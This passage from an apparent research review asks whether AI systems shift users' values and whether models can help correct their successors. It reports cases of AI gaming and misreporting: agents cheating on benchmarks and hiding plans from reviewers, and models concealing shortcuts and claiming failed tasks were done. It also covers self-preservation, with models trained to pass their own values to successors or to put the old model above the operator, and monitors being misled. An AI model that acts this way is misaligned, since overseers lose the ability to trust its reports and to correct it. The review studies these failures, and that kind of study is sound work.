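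Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything or promoting any value, because most companies do not set out to build an assistant that argues for one side. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write three pieces of advice for strangers, such as someone choosing between a better job and a partner's wishes, and to fill in a questionnaire about their values. Three-quarters talked to one of the chatbots for up to ten minutes before writing the second piece. The rest read a fixed text that the same models had helped to write.

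People who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, and less to obligations to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with people who read the text. It had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI. Although all three chatbots moved people in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues found no evidence that people's values or advice had become more alike.

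The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change judgments. This experiment measured verdicts on particular cases, while the earlier one measured general priorities, so the results do not strictly conflict. Together they suggest that a single conversation with a chatbot that has not been instructed to persuade does little permanent harm.

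Regular users have many conversations with a model, and training may itself reward models for influencing them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on the ratings of people from many countries, and two years later invited 530 of the raters back to try them. The raters preferred these models to a generic one, but the models were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people trust and prefer sycophantic AI more, even though it makes them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. If both findings hold for the same users, using sycophantic models makes people more likely to reward sycophancy. Nobody has yet tested this by following one group through several rounds of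 training.

### Everyone consults the same adviser

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that feedback loops between people and AI can lock a whole population into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a new noisy measurement every round. They tell an AI their current beliefs, and it combines these and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence even though it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

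Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Among $N-1$ people, each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence that rests on an old measurement by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this number is 0.9, the echoes of a measurement shrink and add up to at most ten times its proper weight. New measurements can still outweigh it, so beliefs converge on the truth. If the number is 1.1, the echoes grow without limit, and errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people learn later. In all 15 of Qiu and colleagues' simulations at 1.1, the group became certain of a false answer. With 100 people, a weight of only 0.1 in each direction is enough to bring the number to the threshold of 1.

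The conclusion holds only if nobody corrects for the feedback loop. People who knew that the AI was repeating their own views could give those repetitions less weight, as the model at the end of a copying chain could do with its data if it had information about where the data came from. Qiu and colleagues also note that people probably give less weight to each opinion as the group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

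They then simulated the process in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with different opinions on a topic from Reddit, and also an authority that summarised their views and advised them. In all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg's refusal to retire had ruined her legacy, the average moved from about the middle of the scale to 0.9 out of 1. The starting opinions came from real Reddit posts, but one model wrote all the later ones and no new evidence entered, so this was close to a copying chain. The extremes may reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's prior more than how people's opinions change. Kirk and colleagues found another reason for caution when they had GPT-4o play each of their participants. It ranked the models much as people did overall, but it predicted individual judgments poorly, and its feedback over a conversation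 developed differently from theirs.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

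They call this early evidence, which seems right. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and people who raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot have not necessarily changed their moral views. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasters, points the other way. It compared the kinds of question on which people and language models made errors. Before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, presumably because the models had learned from the same sources as people. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters were absorbing the models' errors, we would expect it to have risen. The mix of questions may also have changed, so this result isn't decisive either.

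### A gap that closes from both sides

These findings complicate the hope that a deferential system's error shrinks with each round, because the gap between a system and its users also shrinks if the users move. Take the assistant whose users want a level of detail of 80, and suppose it starts at 20. In each round the assistant covers a share $a$ of the gap and the users cover a share $b$. They meet at

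$$\frac{a \times 80 + b \times 20}{a+b}.$$

Suppose an assistant starts at 20 on some scale, its users' preferences start at 80, and each moves toward the other every round. If the assistant covers half of the remaining gap each time and users cover a tenth, they meet at 70. If both cover a tenth, they meet at 50. If the assistant covers a tenth and users cover three-tenths, they meet at 35, much nearer to where the assistant began. The gap disappears in all three cases, so a company that asked its users each month how well the assistant suited them would see steady improvement every time, both in their answers and in its click data.

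Whether 35 is a failure depends on why users moved. They may have discovered that they needed only short answers, or just become used to them. Glickman and Sharot found that people learn useful corrections and biases equally readily. In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased one raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to how much people varied, the two effects were the same size, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People who resisted the harmful influence would probably miss the useful one too.

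### Which changes should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which of a person's preferences a system should serve when those preferences change. It finds that common training practices most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or for keeping them from changing. A system rewarded by future ratings can raise them by giving better answers or by making people easier to please.

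One proposal is to ignore any change in preferences that the learner caused, and to judge the learner by what people would have wanted without it. This removes the reward for manipulation, but it also excludes many changes that people would want to keep. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a chatbot's answers during two weeks of normal use and later rated 71 of the conversations again. Some changed their ratings after they had run the code or cooked the recipe. The chatbot caused those changes, in that they would not have happened without its advice, but the later ratings are surely the better guide to what these people value.

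The opposing view is that some changes in values are legitimate moral learning, whether a person or a model prompts them. Few people today would want a system that had permanently adopted the moral opinions of 1800. A person who drops a prejudice after a chatbot points out a fact she had overlooked is not obviously worse off than if a friend had pointed it out. But this view needs some way to recognise an improvement, and moral questions have no known correct answers to check against.

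If human values are what people would endorse with adequate information and reflection, then that information should include how a preference came about. A user may learn that she came to like long answers because she hardly ever saw a short one. That change in preference should not count if she then wants to try short answers, but it probably should if she has since found the detail useful. It seems right to me to ask her whether she still endorses the preference, but her answer may not settle the matter, because if her standards have changed, she will use the new ones when she reflects. Wei Dai worried about overseers whose judgments were distorted from the start, whereas here the system itself may have distorted them.

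### Telling learning from influence

The most direct test these experiments suggest is to compare users with people who have not been exposed to the system, as Glickman and Sharot did with the abstract patterns. A difference between the groups shows that the system changed its users, but not that the change was bad, because users may have learned something from the system that the unexposed group did not.

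Giving different groups assistants with opposite slants is more informative, as Jakesch and colleagues did with one assistant that argued for social media and one that argued against it. If each group moves towards its own assistant's view, at least one group has moved for reasons unrelated to the merits. If both groups end up with the same view, they are more likely to have learned something.

Waiting helps with effects like the one Rahman and colleagues found, which had faded by the next task. But it can't always separate learning from persuasion. After a chatbot deliberately shifted people's moral judgments, those judgments were even further from their starting point two weeks later. Waiting is most useful when people see in the meantime how the advice worked out, as they did with the recipe.

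Unexposed people will become harder to find as models write more of what everyone reads. A company could instead randomly assign some users to an assistant with a different style and keep them there for several rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. If users given short answers came to prefer short ones, and those given long answers came to prefer long ones, the company would know that it couldn't use either group's clicks to decide what length to aim for.

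## Whether current AI systems help to correct their successors

A company that cannot rely on its users' clicks might use its current model to help correct the next one. Christiano assumes that this will work, because a system that is roughly right about what people want should try to make the next one better. AI models now write training data, run experiments and audit newer models, so researchers can test parts of that assumption.

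Helping takes several abilities, and a system could be good at one and bad at the others. Suppose the company's assistant, which has a bias toward long answers, helps to train next month's model. It has to accept correction by letting the company train the bias away. It should also report the bias, since the company may not have noticed it. If it does some of the repair work, it has to design training that removes the bias even on kinds of questions that nobody has tested.

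### Repairing faults that people have defined

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

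Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. If 1 is a perfect score, the share of the gap that a method closes on one benchmark is

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a mean of 30%, and if any benchmark does not improve, the mean is zero. The table shows the best results that Chen and colleagues report.

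| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
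| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The repairs also held in some new conditions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models also did better in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and grades its behaviour. But when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so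 the range of measures that people had chosen was important to the success.

All ten of the best methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Having more attempts also favours the agents by chance. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only through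 measurement noise, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about one for the best of four.

To judge whether the agents needed guidance, it is more informative to compare 30 runs that the researchers started from a human idea with another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

People chose the faults, the benchmarks and the tests of whether a repair generalised, so the study covers errors that tests can already reveal. It leaves Gillen's objection about hidden faults largely unanswered. The agents were also told to do this work, so their success shows ability but is little evidence of what they would do unprompted. A model that mainly sought reward would also have had reason to raise its scores on these measures.

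The researchers identified 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fall into more than one group. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating.

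### Older models that check newer ones

In most of these experiments a strong model repaired a much weaker one, but a successor is usually stronger than the model that helps build it. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. Sonnet could only write training data, and a solution had to reduce the ten faults overall without making any of them significantly worse. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

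This is the closest test so far of the step Christiano had in mind, and it went well. But Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. The audit covered the ten faults, so a score close to the released model's does not mean the two models were equally safe overall.

Anthropic already uses older models to check newer ones. Its *System Card* (2026) assesses Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Their predecessor, Mythos 5, helped conduct about 4,100 test sessions and judged the results.

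The same document describes a failure of this approach. Anthropic had used older, less capable models to look for ways to cheat in the simulated computer tasks it uses to train new models, but they missed some that the new model found during training. A later review concluded that around half of these tasks either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them. It also found that weaker models catch more of these openings when they have much more computing time and better instructions. A less capable model can therefore find some of a successor's likely faults, but a quick check is not enough.

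### Shortcuts that nobody asked about

A system that finds a fault is useful to its developers only if it reports it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes many cases where systems did not report faults they had found. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects.

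Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several agents' approaches to a task and describe how they differed. One approach had got its high score by blatant cheating. The model did not mention this, and Greenblatt spent time having it refine the merged result. When he finally asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it. Another model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw error messages, and reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a job badly.

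Models that reviewed other models' work did somewhat better, but a confident write-up could mislead them, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Claude Opus 4.8 decided which suspicious cases were real for the count of cheating agents above, so if it was as easily misled, the true figure may be higher than 2.4%.

The models often answered honestly when asked, so part of the remedy is for developers to ask every model whether it finished the work, what it left out and whether it took shortcuts. But developers have to know enough to ask the right questions, and Christiano's argument depends on a system that brings up problems nobody has thought of.

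Greenblatt suspects that the cause is training on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader cannot see that a model skipped part of the work, the model scores better by keeping quiet about it than by admitting it. He notes that his tasks were unusually hard and ran for a long time without supervision, and he expects fewer such problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks comparable to his. He thought it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like, as they do in much of alignment research.

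Anthropic's figures suggest that newer models are more honest about their work. For its September 2026 assessment, the company searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks the models had in common, it found such reports in 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. However, it more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

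Greenblatt and Anthropic could both be right. Anthropic's search was designed to catch only clear contradictions, and a report that leaves out a shortcut may not contain one. The search also covered training tasks, which may differ from long projects that push a model to its limits. Outright false reports do seem to be becoming rarer, but the argument depends on whether models have become more willing to volunteer their own faults, which is still unclear.

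### What a model would put into its successor

Models might also resist correction, or pass on the values they already have. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) cites evidence that some models have acted to keep their values under training. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) examines whether a model's idea of what it is could have a similar effect. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any mention of wishes, intentions or value judgments.

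The training nevertheless changed which corrections the models accepted. When a maintainer proposed to replace a model's preferences, versions that identified with their preferences refused 24 percentage points more often than the unmodified models. Versions that identified with their goal refused a new goal 8 points more often. But the models mostly became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with.

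Hao and Ho then told each model that it had built a more capable successor and would soon be retired. The model could train the successor to be a continuation of itself, an independent system that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or an independent system that follows the operator.

| What the model identifies with | Own continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
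|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added (unmodified models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor has new weights and runs as a new process, so a model that identifies with its weights or its process cannot survive in it. A successor can share the old model's family, goal or preferences, and versions that identified with one of these chose continuation nearly half the time. When Hao and Ho let the models adjust a successor's training examples, all five kinds of version increased the share of examples that taught their own self-description in 67% to 88% of answers.

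The reassuring figure of 96% for the unmodified models depends on the question. In another scenario, the model was the last one with its preferences, and none of the four options left the decision to the operator. The unmodified models then chose to give the successor their own preferences 98% of the time. They may have treated this as the default. Still, the result suggests that developers should not expect a model to leave a choice to people unless that option is available and clear.

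The questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and no model built anything. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether the effect would survive further training. They also deliberately chose the self-descriptions, so the study does not measure how common such tendencies are in released models. Still, the study shows that deference to the operator can weaken sharply after a small amount of training that never mentions deference.

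Passing an old model's values on to its successor would be harmless if those values were right. Otherwise, the successor inherits the old model's mistakes instead of learning its values from people.

### A goal that gives no reason to resist

One response is Rubi Hudson's proposal, published in October 2025, for turning almost any goal into one that gives a system no reason to avoid correction. Correction here means any change to the system's goal that arrives through an approved channel, including an order to shut down.

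Suppose a system expects 10 points from carrying out a plan, and disabling its off switch would cost 1 point. If it cannot simply refuse an order to stop, disabling the switch may be worth the cost. Hudson first gives the system a free way to refuse updates, so there is no longer any point in paying to disable the switch. The system then predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates, and it receives that prediction immediately as its whole reward. It gets the same amount whether or not it really refuses. Finally, a small bonus $\delta$ tips the balance towards accepting:

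$$\text{reward} = (\text{predicted value of the action if updates are refused}) + \delta \ \text{if it accepts updates}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a system that leaves the switch alone earns 10.1 if it accepts updates and 10 if it refuses them. If it disables the switch, it earns 9.1 or 9 respectively. The system therefore carries out its plan, leaves the switch alone and stops if told to.

Hudson proved that this works for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The system also performs as well as it would have with the original goal until an update arrives, provided, roughly, that the world responds to its actions in the same way whichever goal it has. The method requires tampering to have some disadvantage for the system. If disabling the switch had none, the system would be indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone.

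A corrigible system could still build a successor that resists correction, so Hudson extends the method to later systems. The old system can veto updates to every system descended from it without penalty, and it receives a bonus for not using the veto. It is also penalized for creating systems that are not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such systems. In practice, developers would have to decide what counts as creating a successor, which could be difficult when a model writes a few thousand training examples for another.

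Hudson tested the basic method in two small grid worlds. In one, the system had to cross squares that might shut it down, and it was meant to disable the unauthorised shutdown squares but leave the authorised ones working. With the transformed goal, it usually did so. Ordinary training, rewarding updates and forcing the system to accept updates almost never produced this behaviour.

In the other test, the system earned points for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update to pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, which was to keep picking fruit normally and accept the update. A large reward for being updated also worked well, except that the system sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside it to look for an update.

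These tests provide little evidence about language models so far, since Hudson did not train any. The method also covers only one of the abilities the argument needs. A system with a transformed goal would accept an update, but would keep people informed only if the original goal gave it a reason to. It could still leave the failed script out of its report, and its developers might never know that it needed an update.

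### From one successor to many

These experiments all cover a single step, from one system to the next. The earlier recursion for a system's error gives some idea of what could happen over many steps. If every generation adds 10 points of a fault, and repair removes the same share each time as in the study by Chen and colleagues, the fault eventually levels off. It would level off at about 10 points for reward hacking, where repair removed 96%, and at about 38 for sycophancy, where it removed 26%. Nobody has measured how much new error a generation adds, and a share achieved on a small model in two days may not apply to a large one.

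Chen and colleagues expect faults to take longer to fix. Their agents could try many ideas because each attempt took about half an hour of training. Agents could make far fewer attempts at fixing a fault that appears only after an AI has worked for several days, whereas developers can often measure gains in capability quickly. In the recursion, the share of error corrected would then fall, while each generation would add at least as much new error as before.

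Short experiments are also poor at detecting rare failures. If a model shaped 60 successors and all of them turned out well, the failure rate for each handover could still be nearly 5%. At 5%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 generations is 64%. People lose some time if they notice the failure and return to the previous model, but the fault may become permanent if the faulty successor trains the next one.

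Actual releases do not improve steadily either. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, another earlier model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many ways besides the help they had from older models.

A better experiment would have each model prepare the training of the next for ten or more generations. Researchers could plant faults at the start that only they knew about, then record whether each model reported and repaired them, and whether the chain introduced new ones. Such a test would still be short compared with years of AI development, but it could show whether repairs accumulate, which a single handover cannot.

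### Models of AI evolution

Researchers have also used evolutionary theory to look further ahead, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about selection. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that carry sets of "beliefs". Each belief affects a model's score on alignment tests and has a separate true value for the world. Models that score well leave more copies.

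In the simplest version of the simulation, the final test scores were about 0.4 whatever the correlation between test effect and true value. The average true value ended near zero when the correlation was 0, and at 0.40 when it was 1. This is because the simulation selects only on test scores, so true value rises only as far as it is correlated with them. The simulation cannot show how strong that correlation is for real alignment tests.

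In Eicher's more complex versions, the share of beliefs that were harmful but looked good on tests fell by 4.4 percentage points when the evaluators improved, and by 8.7 points when better evaluators were combined with changing tests and random variation between generations. Changing only the tests lowered the average true value. The exact numbers mean little outside the simulation, but new tests plausibly help more when the people who design them are also getting better at recognising harm.

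Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when evolution would favour AI systems that help people, even though helping takes resources that the systems could use to make more copies of themselves. In their model, a technical failure can strike all the copies in one family at once. If people mainly restore the copies that helped them, helping works as a kind of insurance against such failures.

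For example, suppose a family of AI systems doubles in a normal period if none of its copies help people, and grows by half if they all do. In one period out of ten, a shared failure destroys every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. The family then grows fastest in the long run if 40% of its copies are helpful. It would instead grow fastest with no helpful copies if people couldn't tell which copies were helpful and restored all of them equally, or if the family could restore a third of its unhelpful copies without people.

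Lo and Zhao similarly find that evolution favours helpfulness only while people can identify it accurately and AI systems still depend on people. If people impose strong penalties but judge behaviour poorly, systems that only appear to comply can do better than those that do comply. If people use restrictions to establish helpful behaviour and later lift them, the behaviour gradually disappears unless something else continues to reward it.

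The model assumes that behaviour passes from one generation to the next and that the families with the fastest long-run growth take over. If so, even many generations of good behaviour under close control would be weak evidence about behaviour after that control ends. The model is not a forecast for a company that still decides which AI systems to train and release.
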